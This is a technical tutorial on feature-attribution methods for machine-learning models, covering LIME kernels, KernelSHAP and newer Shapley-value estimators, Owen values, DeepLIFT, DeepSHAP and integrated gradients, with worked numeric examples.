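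According to *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Banzhaf value is a part's average contribution at probability $p = 1/2$, while the Shapley value averages that contribution over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1. The Shapley value of a is 4, the average of $2 + 4p$ over that range. With a kernel of this kind, LIME uses a single $p$, set by the kernel width.

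The Shapley kernel makes the attributions add up to the right total and also divides that total correctly among the parts. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method* tests regressions that constrain the attributions to the right total but use other kernels, including one whose weight doubles with each extra part kept. In the three-word document, that kernel gives coefficients of about 4.22, 2.22 and 0.56. They add up to 7, but c receives 0.56 although it adds exactly 1 to every coalition it joins. LIME with a free constant gives c a coefficient of 1, but its coefficients don't add up to 7. With the Shapley kernel, c receives 1 and the coefficients add up to 7.

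### Local behaviour and shares of a total

LIME's coefficients describe how the score behaves near the input, where the kernel defines "near". For someone who plans to edit the document but keep most of it, LIME's 5 is a better guide to word *a*'s effect on the score than the Shapley value of 4. The Shapley value is the right number for dividing the whole difference in score between this document and the reference, here an empty document, among the words.

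Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's loss, kernel and penalty are chosen heuristically and violate local accuracy, consistency or both, leading to unintuitive results. This is a strong objection if the user wants to divide the score among the features. But coefficients that describe local behaviour need not add up to the score, just as the slope of a hill at one point need not match the hill's height.

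KernelSHAP's linear model also predicts masked scores poorly. In the table above, it is off by 2 on four of the eight masks, and it gives the document without b a score of 5 when the real score is 3. The regression still returns the exact Shapley values however badly the model fits, so a KernelSHAP user can't judge from the quality of the fit whether the attributions are correct.

How well the linear model fits is informative in LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a linear model may not be faithful if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, and they propose measuring the fit on the masked copies and showing it to the user. In the three-word example, LIME's linear model explains 92% of the weighted variation in the scores with the factor-of-three kernel and 84% with equal weights. A much lower figure would be a reason not to rely on the coefficients. However, the fit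 is measured only on the masks that LIME can make. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as retro, which no list of present and absent patches can explain.

The limit of $K$ parts is useful too. A full set of Shapley values for a page of text has hundreds of entries, most of them small. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that told newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's short list of words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure had hidden a fault in the data that a few words were enough to reveal. (One can cut a list of Shapley values to its largest entries as well, but they then no longer add up to the score.)

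LIME also lets the user choose the neighbourhood, which is useful if they have a reason to prefer one. Most people keep the default, and the theory of LIME gives reason to worry about that choice.

### What kernel width does to LIME

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, gave the first mathematical analysis of LIME. They studied a simplified version for tables of numbers, applied to linear models. With enough samples, its coefficients settle near values proportional to the model's gradient, so inputs the model ignores get coefficients of about zero. But the coefficients can misrepresent the relative importance of the other inputs. For the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight further inputs that it ignored, a kernel width of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two inputs matter equally. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ was zero. They also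 showed that the linear model's prediction for the input being explained generally has an error that more samples do not remove.

Their second 2020 paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, covers the software's default settings. LIME divides each numerical feature into four bins with equal shares of the training data. It makes altered copies of the input by picking a random bin for each feature and then a value within that bin. A feature counts as present if its new value falls in the same bin as the original. The explanation therefore refers to an income range, and two applicants who fall into the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model scores them differently.

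With these settings, the width doesn't affect the coefficients for a linear model, but the number of bins can. In one experiment with ten features spread evenly between −10 and 10, changing from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

LIME's default kernel width for tables is also so large that the explanations are hardly local. Garreau and von Luxburg give it as $\sqrt{0.75d}$ for $d$ features. At that width, a copy in which every feature has moved to another bin still has 51% of the weight of an unchanged copy. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the default as $0.75\sqrt{d}$, which would make that weight 41% under the same formula. As the kernel becomes very wide, a feature's coefficient approaches the average output when the feature is in its original bin minus the average output when it is not, with all the other features varying freely. This describes the model's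 behaviour over most of its range more than near one applicant.

LIME's text version is more local. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) show in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that a masked copy's weight depends only on the share of distinct words removed. At the default kernel width, their formula gives a copy that has lost half its words about half the weight of the full text, and one that has lost nine-tenths about 2%. They also prove that if a model only checks whether a certain word is present, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0, and that LIME's explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of its explanations of each, as with Shapley values.

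For more complex models, changing the width can reverse the sign of a coefficient. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" in one document had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose it. Garreau and von Luxburg found similar sign changes with a non-linear model of wine data. A user who sees a single explanation cannot tell whether its signs would change at a different width.

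Very narrow kernels cause a different problem. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, explained a random forest trained on wine data and got coefficients of zero at a width of 0.1. Garreau and von Luxburg state that the coefficients always go to zero as the kernel narrows, but this does not follow from their formula. The formula leaves out the software's default *ridge* penalty, which adds the squared coefficients to the quantity that the fit minimises. Without that penalty, the coefficients approach a form of leave-one-out, like the 6, 4 and 1 above. The penalty explains the zeros. In their version of LIME, moving one feature to another bin at a width of 0.1 multiplies a copy's weight by $e^{-50}$. Errors on the altered copies then add almost nothing to the quantity being minimised, while any nonzero coefficient still adds to the penalty, so the fit sets all the coefficients to nearly zero.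 Such an explanation reflects the settings of the regression and gives no information about the model.

*OptiLIME* (2020) ran LIME at a range of kernel widths and found that wider kernels gave more stable coefficients but a worse fit. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, found that the spread of the altered copies also determines which features LIME picks. In their synthetic data, three of the eight features sorted the examples into regions, and each region had its own set of three features that determined the label. With the default spread, LIME mostly picked the features that separate the regions. When they cut the spread to a tenth for a point in one region, LIME picked the three features that determined the label there.

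Both results are valid, since one describes the whole dataset and the other a small part of it. But readers need to know the width and the sampling scheme to tell which of these an explanation describes. Published settings vary widely. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) compares KernelSHAP with LIME at a width of 0.1, while $0.75\sqrt{d}$ is about 2.4 for ten features. The two figures may refer to different measures of distance, so a paper must also report its distance measure before anyone can interpret its LIME coefficients.

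### Occlusion and Anchors

*Occlusion* is leave-one-out for images, usually done by covering each patch in turn with a grey square. Sarpong and Commey group it with LIME because both depend on which altered copies one chooses to test. An image with 100 patches takes 101 runs of the network, compared with several thousand for LIME. Occlusion also doesn't fit a linear model, so it avoids the risk of a bad fit, an advantage that *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) notes in a closely related method for tables. But occlusion never covers two patches at once, so when either of two patches would be enough, it fails as leave-one-out does on "1 OR 1".

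Ribeiro and colleagues later developed *Anchors*, which also tests altered copies but produces an if-then rule instead of coefficients. An anchor is a set of conditions that nearly always keeps the model's decision the same, whatever happens to the rest of the input. Suppose a search engine shows the three-word document only if its score is above 5. With a and b in place, the score is 6 or 7 whether or not c is there, so "a and b are present" is an anchor. The word a alone is not, because the score is above 5 in only two of the four documents that contain it. From the rule, a user can see when to expect the same decision again, which neither LIME nor KernelSHAP shows directly. The rule doesn't measure how much a and b each contributed. Anchors also apply only to decisions, so a bare relevance score has no anchor until someone sets a threshold.

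## How can Shapley values be estimated without trying every subset?

The exact formula uses all $2^d$ coalitions. A 200-word document has $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ of them, far more than any computer could score. Below, a *call* is one evaluation of the value function, which takes one run of the network for each reference input.

### Models with an exact shortcut

Linear models have a simple formula for Shapley values, and TreeSHAP computes exact values for decision trees in polynomial time, so neither requires summing over every subset. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2021) that neural networks almost certainly have no such shortcut in general. They proved that if the inputs are independent, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output.

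Half of that result follows from the efficiency axiom. The attributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output, so anyone who has the attributions can work out the average. If a network outputs 1 when its yes-or-no inputs satisfy a logical formula and 0 otherwise, its average output over random inputs is the share of inputs that satisfy the formula. Computer scientists don't expect a fast general method for counting those inputs. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, note that even approximating Shapley values to within a guaranteed percentage is NP-hard. Guarantees for practical estimators therefore limit the error relative to something else, such as the size of the scores.

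Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, extend exact computation to tensor networks, which represent a huge table of outputs as many small linked tables. If the small tables form a chain, exact marginal SHAP values take polynomial time to compute, and far less time with enough parallel processors. The same holds for decision trees, tree ensembles, linear models and linear recurrent networks, which all convert to such chains.

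They also study binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. The computation remains hard when the number of layers is fixed, but it takes polynomial time when the number of neurons per layer is fixed. Fixing the number of neurons helps because each neuron in the first layer only counts how many of its $d$ inputs agree with its weights, so $W$ neurons can produce at most $(d+1)^W$ combinations of counts. Three neurons and 200 inputs give about 8 million combinations, which a computer can handle. The result isn't practical for modern language models, whose layers have thousands of neurons and whose weights aren't binary.

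### Averaging over random orders

The simplest estimate follows the definition of the Shapley value. It draws $m$ random orders of the players, adds the players one at a time in each order, and averages the change in value when each player joins. The orders share the empty and full coalitions, so this takes at most $m(d-1)+2$ calls. The estimates are unbiased and always add up to the right total.

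The typical error for player $i$ is $\sigma_i/\sqrt{m}$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of what the player adds across orders. In the three-word document, *a* adds 2 in half the orders and 6 in the other half, so $\sigma_a = 2$. With 100 orders the typical error is 0.2, and halving it takes 400 orders. The word *c* always adds 1, so one order gives its exact value.

This method is inefficient because each score helps to estimate at most two players' values, those of the player who has just arrived and the player who arrives next. An alternative, *maximum sample reuse*, uses every score for every player, counting it positively for the players in the coalition and negatively for the rest. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) explains why this often does worse. Its error depends on the size of the scores,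 while the error from random orders depends on the differences between neighbouring scores. Adding 100 to every score therefore makes the reused estimates much noisier, even though it changes no Shapley value.

### KernelSHAP with a sample of masks

KernelSHAP also uses every score for every player, but without this problem. It samples masks with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel and fits its constrained linear model to their scores. Its estimates are slightly biased because a regression solution is not a simple average of its data. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2021) compared KernelSHAP with an unbiased version, which is a form of maximum sample reuse. They found that the original has negligible bias and much lower variance, so it is usually the better choice. They also showed how to estimate the attributions' uncertainty and detect when they have converged.

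The quality of the linear fit affects the accuracy of the attributions only when KernelSHAP uses a sample of the masks instead of all of them. If the value function is exactly linear, a little over $d$ masks can be enough to recover the exact Shapley values. Otherwise, the attributions depend on which masks were sampled, and the worse the linear fit, the larger the resulting error.

A simple change reduces it. Whenever the sample includes a mask, *paired sampling* adds the complement, which keeps exactly what the first mask removed. In the three-word document, {a, b} scores 6 and its complement {c} scores 1, a difference of 5. The pair {a, c} and {b} differs by 3, and the full and empty documents differ by 7. Writing the attributions as $\phi_a$, $\phi_b$ and $\phi_c$, the linear model must then satisfy

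$$\phi_a + \phi_b + \phi_c = 7, \qquad \phi_a + \phi_b - \phi_c = 5, \qquad \phi_a + \phi_c - \phi_b = 3.$$

The solution is 4, 2 and 1, which are the exact Shapley values, and it takes six calls instead of eight. The linear model's errors are the same for both masks in a pair, so they cancel in the differences.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* explains why paired sampling reduces error in general. Any value function is the sum of an *even* part, which has the same value for a coalition and its complement, and an *odd* part, which changes sign between them. The Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and paired sampling separates it from the even part, which then no longer adds noise. In Musco and Witter's experiments, pairing cut the squared error of their own estimator by a factor of about four or more at every sample size.

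Pairing uses half the calls on complements, so it is not guaranteed to help. For the unbiased estimators, Li, Yu and Low (2026) prove in *Adalina* that pairing lowers the error whenever the product of a mask's score and its complement's score is positive on average. A classifier's probabilities meet this condition as long as some pair has two nonzero scores, but a relevance score that can be negative may not.

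### Choosing the masks better

Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP fits the same linear model as KernelSHAP, so its coefficients are also the attributions. It differs only in how often it draws each mask, and it reweights the masks to compensate. In regression, a data point's *leverage* measures how much the fit depends on that point. Musco and Witter show that here a mask keeping the set $S$ has leverage $1/\binom{d}{|S|}$. Sampling masks in proportion to leverage therefore amounts to picking a size from 1 to $d-1$ uniformly at random, then picking a random set of that size.

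KernelSHAP samples very small and very large sets of features more often than leverage sampling does. For a 200-word document, about 17% of KernelSHAP's random masks keep only one word or remove only one, compared with 1% under leverage sampling.

The guarantee has two steps. With a number of calls of order $d\log d + d/\epsilon$, Leverage SHAP's regression error is, with high probability, at most $1+\epsilon$ times the smallest possible. It follows that

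$$\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2,$$

where $\hat\phi$ are the estimates and $\gamma$ measures how badly even the best linear model fits the scores. The bound is therefore weak for a network with strong interactions. (Later work by Chen and colleagues in 2025 proved comparable guarantees for KernelSHAP itself.)

Musco and Witter tested the methods on tree models because TreeSHAP can compute their exact Shapley values. On a crime dataset with 101 features, using ten calls per feature, the average squared error relative to the squared size of the attributions was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the SHAP library's version, which uses pairing and avoids repeated masks, and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. The square roots of these figures correspond to errors of about 34%, 15% and 12% of the size of the attributions.

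### Fitting trees and polynomials

A linear model can't represent interactions, so several newer estimators fit a more flexible function to the sampled scores and then compute that function's Shapley values exactly. This only works if those values take little computation.

Witter and colleagues fit boosted decision trees, which TreeSHAP can handle. The trees won't match the network perfectly, so they add a correction based on the additivity axiom:

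$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(g) + \phi_i(v - g),$$

where $g$ is the fitted function. They compute the first term exactly and estimate the second by maximum sample reuse. This works well here because the scores being reused are the trees' errors, which are small if the trees fit well. To avoid bias, they split the sample into ten parts and correct each set of trees using the part it was not trained on. The method, Regression MSR, also returns exact values once it has seen every coalition, a property called *consistency*.

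With 40 calls per feature, the tree-fitting estimator had an average relative squared error of 0.00014 across eight datasets, compared with 0.00046 for Leverage SHAP, 0.00088 for KernelSHAP and 0.00148 for random orders. But the models for the datasets with 30 or more features were random forests, which favours an estimator that fits trees. With few calls, the estimator does worse than KernelSHAP because its trees have too little data.

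ProxySPEX, from Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, also fits boosted trees but then rewrites them as a sum of *parity functions*. For a set of players $T$, the parity function $\chi_T$ is −1 if a coalition contains an odd number of the members of $T$, and +1 otherwise. The score of the three-word document is

$$2.5 - 2\chi_a - \chi_b - 0.5\chi_c + \chi_{ab}.$$

If $\beta_T$ is the coefficient of $\chi_T$, the Shapley values are

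$$\phi_i = -2\sum_{T \ni i,\ |T|\ \text{odd}} \frac{\beta_T}{|T|},$$

which gives 4, 2 and 1 again. The term $\chi_{ab}$ is even and drops out. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 parity terms were enough to match the full set of trees on film reviews and image captions. They also found that large interactions in language models usually come with large interactions among subsets of the same words, a pattern that boosted trees learn easily.

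ProxySPEX can explain long texts, including reviews of 256 to 512 words, with between $2d\log_2 d$ and $8d\log_2 d$ calls. It is designed mainly to predict the scores of masked texts, where it did 15% to 25% better than a linear model. As an estimator of Shapley values, it has no correction step and isn't consistent. Witter and colleagues report that it is more accurate than KernelSHAP up to about five calls per player, but less accurate with more calls.

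One likely reason is the choice of masks. If all masks are equally likely, nearly every mask of a 200-word text keeps between 80 and 120 words. Those sizes carry only about a fifth of the weight in the Shapley formula, so the trees must extrapolate to masks of other sizes.

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds terms for chosen groups of players to KernelSHAP's linear model. A group's term counts only if the whole group is present, like the bonus of 4 for *a* and *b*. The estimate of a player's Shapley value is the player's own coefficient plus an equal share of the coefficient of each group it belongs to. These estimates are consistent for any choice of groups.

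PolySHAP's drawback is that it needs more model calls than it has terms, and 200 words form 19,900 pairs and over 1.3 million triples. The pair terms don't have to be fitted explicitly, though, because Fumagalli and colleagues prove that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives exactly the same estimates as PolySHAP with all pairs and the same paired masks, provided there are enough masks to fit the pairs. Only adding triples or larger groups can improve on those estimates, and the researchers found the gains modest with 60 or more players.

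OddSHAP, the method in *An Odd Estimator*, avoids most of those terms. It uses ProxySPEX to find the most important parity functions with an odd number of players, then fits only those and the single-player terms, weighted by the Shapley kernel. It computes its values with the formula above and is consistent. It limits the fit to about one term for every ten calls. With fewer than ten calls per player, it returns the trees' Shapley values without correction.

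The same paper compares these estimators at roughly 100 calls per player. The table gives average squared errors, which can be compared only within a column.

| Estimator | Sentiment network, 14 words (1,440 calls) | Vision transformer, 16 patches (1,705 calls) | Boosted trees, 101 features (11,126 calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sample reuse | 0.00075 | 0.00012 | 36 |
| Random orders | 0.00062 | 0.00012 | 2.7 |
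| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000035 | 0.75 |
| PolySHAP with triples | 0.000080 | 0.000038 | – |
| Trees, uncorrected | 0.00036 | 0.000046 | 5.3 |
| Regression MSR | 0.000031 | 0.000010 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.000013 | 0.13 |

Regression MSR is the most accurate on both neural networks, and OddSHAP is the most accurate on the large tree model. On the sentiment network, the correction step reduces the trees' error more than tenfold, while adding triples to a linear model does not help.

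The neural networks in this test had very few players, because computing their true Shapley values means trying every coalition. For larger inputs, all the evidence on accuracy comes from tree models, which may be easier to explain. The paper also tests a fixed set of masks that assumes no interactions among five or more players. Its error was less than a sixth of OddSHAP's on a tree model of breast cancer data, but about 35 times OddSHAP's on the sentiment network. The ranking in the last column may therefore not hold for a network with a 100-word input.

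All these methods draw masks from a distribution fixed in advance. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each new mask to give the most information about the Shapley values, given the scores so far. This improved accuracy when very few model calls were available. Choosing masks this way takes extra computation, which is worthwhile when each call is slow, such as when it requires retraining a model, but less so for a network that runs in milliseconds.

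### Networks trained to explain

Someone who needs thousands of explanations can train a second network to produce them. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes an input $x$ and outputs all $d$ attributions in a single pass. Training doesn't require any true Shapley values. It minimises KernelSHAP's regression error, averaged over many inputs and random masks:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_S\left[\Big(v_x(S) - v_x(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\hat\phi_i(x)\Big)^2\right]$$

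Here $v_x$ is the value function for input $x$, and the masks $S$ follow the Shapley kernel. A final adjustment makes the attributions sum to the right total. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) applies the same idea to vision transformers, using attention masking to remove image patches.

With a trained explainer, the user cannot reduce the error by making more calls, as they could with a sampling method, because the explainer gives the same answer every time. Its attributions add up to the correct total even when it divides that total badly among the features, so checking the sum does not show whether they are accurate.

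The training loss doesn't show how accurate the explainer is either. For attributions with the right total, the average squared error equals $2(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-1})$ times the gap between the loss and its minimum. That factor is about 11.7 for 200 words. But the minimum is above zero whenever the inputs interact, and nobody knows its value, so a high loss may come from a bad explainer or from strong interactions.

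A second source of error is that both methods typically take their scores from a copy of the model trained to handle missing inputs, and the copy may differ from the original. It is therefore sensible to check a sample of explanations against a slow estimator, especially for inputs unlike the training data. One could also use the explainer's output as the fitted function $g$ in Regression MSR and correct it with new model calls, though this would lose some of the speed.

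### Phrases and sentences as players

For long texts, the most practical step is to reduce the number of players. Ten sentences have only 1,024 coalitions, so their Shapley values can be computed exactly. Butler and colleagues used sentences as players for questions about Wikipedia articles. The drawback is that a sentence's value doesn't show which of its words mattered.

*Owen values*, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, keep the individual words as players but put them in groups. They average over only those orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. Take the earlier bonus of 12 that needs all three words, and suppose *a* and *b* form a phrase. The allowed orders are abc, bac, cab and cba, and the last word to arrive earns the bonus. The word *c* therefore receives 6, and *a* and *b* receive 3 each, whereas the Shapley value gives every word 4. Owen values are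 thus a different division of the credit rather than an approximation to Shapley values, and they depend on the grouping. (The two agree when no interaction involves more than two words.)

The SHAP library's partition explainer applies this rule repeatedly, splitting a text into large sections, then smaller ones, and finally words. It never needs to combine half of one distant phrase with half of another, so the number of calls grows with the square of the length instead of exponentially. A balanced hierarchy over four words takes 12 calls, close to the full 16, but one over 200 words takes only about 29,000. With a smaller budget, the explainer splits the most influential groups first and divides the credit of any unsplit group equally among its words. Removing whole phrases together also makes the masked texts more natural. But if the hierarchy splits a phrase such as "not good", the split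 will affect the attributions.

### A budget for a 200-word document

Suppose we want to explain a ranker's score for one document of 200 words, using a single reference input.

| Approach | Calls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every coalition | $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ | Exact |
| 100 random orders | 19,902 | Error of a tenth of each word's standard deviation |
| KernelSHAP, library default | 2,448 | No fixed error; depends on the linear fit |
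| Leverage SHAP, 10 per word | 2,000 | 12% error in the 101-feature test |
| Regression MSR, 40 per word | 8,000 | Needs a good tree fit |
| ProxySPEX | 3,058 to 12,230 | Not consistent |
| PolySHAP with all pairs | over 20,100 | Same as paired KernelSHAP |
| PolySHAP with all triples | over 1.3 million | Impractical |
| OddSHAP, 100 per word | 20,000 | Falls back on trees below 2,000 calls |
| FastSHAP | One pass of the explainer | Requires training; error unknown |
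| Full word hierarchy | About 29,000 | Exact Owen values |
| Ten sentences | 1,024 | Exact, but only for sentences |

If each model call takes 10 milliseconds, 2,000 calls take 20 seconds and 20,000 take over three minutes, although running many masks at once reduces the total time. Explaining ten search results takes ten times as long, and using 100 background documents multiplies the time by another hundred.

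Attributing the prediction to ten sentences is a good place to start, because their Shapley values have no sampling error. For individual words, 2,000 paired masks with leverage sampling are a reasonable next step. Running the estimator twice with different random masks is a useful check. If the top words change between runs, there are too few masks to rank them.

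## How do DeepSHAP and integrated gradients use the network's internals?

Sampling methods must run the network many times to explain one prediction. Anyone with access to the network's internals can instead use *backpropagation*, which works backwards from the output through the layers and finds the gradient for every input in one pass.

The gradient alone is a poor attribution. Suppose a network adds two inputs and caps the sum at 1. At the input (1, 1), a small change to either one leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero, even though the inputs raised the output from 0. DeepSHAP and integrated gradients avoid this problem by measuring the full change in output between a reference input and the actual input.

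### DeepLIFT: multipliers in place of gradients

DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on the reference, and records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two runs. If a neuron's activation is $t$ on the input and $t^0$ on the reference, the difference is $\Delta t = t - t^0$. DeepLIFT divides it among the neurons $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that feed into $t$, so that the contributions add up:

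$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t$$

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property *summation-to-delta*. For the network's output, it is the efficiency axiom.

A *multiplier* is a contribution per unit of difference, $m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = C_{\Delta x \Delta t} / \Delta x$. It resembles a gradient measured over the full step from the reference to the input. A simple network needs two rules:

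- *Linear rule*: in a weighted sum $z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the multiplier of $x_i$ is its weight $w_i$.
- *Rescale rule*: an activation function $y = g(z)$ has only one input, so all of $\Delta y$ must come from $\Delta z$, and the multiplier is $\Delta y / \Delta z$. If $\Delta z$ is almost zero, DeepLIFT uses the gradient instead.

The *chain rule for multipliers* connects the layers. To get from an input $x_i$ to an output $t$, one multiplies along each path through the hidden neurons $y_j$ and adds up the paths:

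$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \sum_j m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j}\, m_{\Delta y_j \Delta t}$$

This has the same form as the chain rule for gradients. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that DeepLIFT with the rescale rule is ordinary backpropagation with each activation function's slope replaced by $\Delta y / \Delta z$.

In this example, a single unit outputs $\max(0, 2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. The function $\max(0, z)$ is a *rectifier*, the most common kind of activation function. The input is (1, 1) and the reference is (0, 0).

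| | Reference | Input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum $z = 2x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Output $y = \max(0, z)$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The rectifier's multiplier is 2/3. The inputs have weights of 2 and 1, so the rescale rule assigns 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 to $x_1$ and 2/3 to $x_2$. The output is 1 with only $x_1$ present, 0 with only $x_2$ and 2 with both, so the exact Shapley values are 3/2 for $x_1$ and 1/2 for $x_2$. The rescale rule's error is about 15% of the size of the attributions, using the same measure as in the tests of sampling methods.

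The error arises because the rescale rule uses only the combined effect of $x_1$ and $x_2$, although $x_1$ can pass the threshold of 1 by itself and $x_2$ cannot. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) explain in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* that the rule treats all of a unit's inputs as a single player, computes that player's Shapley value exactly, and then divides the value among the inputs in proportion to their shares of the weighted sum. With (0, 1) as the reference, only $x_1$ differs from the input, so both methods attribute 2 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$.

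### Inputs that cancel

Shrikumar and colleagues also offer a more accurate rule, *RevealCancel*, which groups a unit's inputs into two players instead of one. The first contains the inputs that raise the weighted sum from its reference value, and the second contains those that lower it. RevealCancel computes each player's Shapley value and divides it among that player's inputs in proportion to their contributions to the sum. In the unit above, both inputs raise the sum, so RevealCancel gives the same 4/3 and 2/3.

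The RevealCancel rule helps when inputs cancel. A network can compute the smaller of two numbers as $x_1 - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. At the input (1, 3), with a reference of (0, 0), the output is 1. The rectifier outputs 0 for both the input and the reference, so the rescale rule gives all the credit to $x_1$. But neither input can raise the minimum while the other is 0, so their Shapley values are 1/2 each, and RevealCancel gives the same values.

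Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on simulated DNA. They inserted short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to into random sequences of 200 letters, and trained a network to detect each pattern and both together. For the "both" task, the rescale rule and integrated gradients sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern no positive credit. RevealCancel corrected this, but it also gave credit to noise when used on the earlier layers. The cleanest results came from using RevealCancel only on the final, fully connected layer and the rescale rule on the earlier layers.

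They also recommend explaining the score before a final sigmoid or softmax, the functions that turn scores into probabilities. If $x_1$ alone raises a probability from 0.5 to nearly 1, its attribution is about 0.5. If $x_2$ then adds the same amount to the score, the probability barely changes and each input's attribution is about 0.25, even though $x_1$ still adds as much to the score.

### DeepSHAP: Shapley values of small components

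Lundberg and Lee saw DeepLIFT's multipliers as a way to combine Shapley values. In DeepSHAP, the multiplier of input $x_j$ to a component $f$ of the network is

$$m_{x_j f} = \frac{\phi_j(f, x)}{x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j]},$$

where $\phi_j(f, x)$ is the Shapley value of $x_j$ in that component alone. These values are easy to compute for weighted sums and for activation functions with one input, where they lead back to the linear and rescale rules.

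Shapley values are also easy to compute for max pooling, which outputs the largest of several numbers. If the inputs are 5, 4 and 0, with a reference of zeros, a plain gradient gives all 5 units of credit to the largest input. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. Either of the first two inputs alone would raise the output to at least 4, so those 4 units are split equally between them, and the remaining 1 goes to the largest.

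Combining exact Shapley values for every component does not always give exact values for the network. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* that the chain rule does not hold for Shapley values in general. In the example unit, the values for the weighted sum and the rectifier are both exact, but the combined result is still wrong.

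The original DeepSHAP used the average of the data as its only reference. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) corrected this in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* by explaining the prediction once for each reference input and averaging the results, as marginal Shapley values require. Suppose the example unit has two references, (0, 0) and (1, 1), with outputs of 0 and 2. The attributions for the input (1, 1) should add up to 1, which is its output of 2 minus the references' average output of 1. The original method instead uses the average reference, (0.5, 0.5), which has an output of 0.5, so its attributions add up to 1.5. Averaging over references corrects the total but leaves the rescale rule's error within each explanation.

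Another weakness is that DeepLIFT's attributions depend on how a network computes its function. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example that simplifies to two formulas that are equal for all non-negative inputs, $\max(0, x_1 - 1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, \max(0, x_1 - 1) - x_2)$. At the input (3, 1), with a reference of zeros, the rescale rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first formula but 2 and −1 for the second. The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Two training runs could therefore, in principle, produce networks with identical outputs but different DeepSHAP explanations.

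Because DeepSHAP works component by component, it can explain a chain of models without their owners having to share them. Chen and colleagues' 2021 paper describes a bank whose model uses a fraud score and a credit score from other companies. KernelSHAP would need to query the whole chain. With DeepSHAP, the bank attributes its prediction to the two scores and sends those attributions to the companies, which distribute them among the original features. The bank and the companies must all use the same set of reference people.

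### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, *integrated gradients*, uses ordinary gradients but evaluates them at many points. It moves from the reference $x'$ to the input $x$ in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. They depend only on the function, not on how the network computes it, because the same is true of gradients.

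In the example unit, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the weighted sum is $3\alpha - 1$. The rectifier is off for the first third of the line and on for the rest, so the gradient for $x_1$ is 0 and then 2, which averages 4/3 over the line. The average for $x_2$ is 2/3. These match the rescale rule's results because the weighted sum changes at a constant rate along the line, so the rectifier's average slope is exactly $\Delta y / \Delta z$. The two methods agree for any network with a single layer of activation functions and a linear output. In deeper networks they can differ, though Sarpong and Commey note that they converge as the input approaches the reference.

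In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points replaces the integral. With ten points, at $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1$, the attributions in the example are 1.4 and 0.7, which add up to 2.1 instead of 2. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, $f(x) - f(x')$, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend comparing the total with this value and adding points if the two differ.

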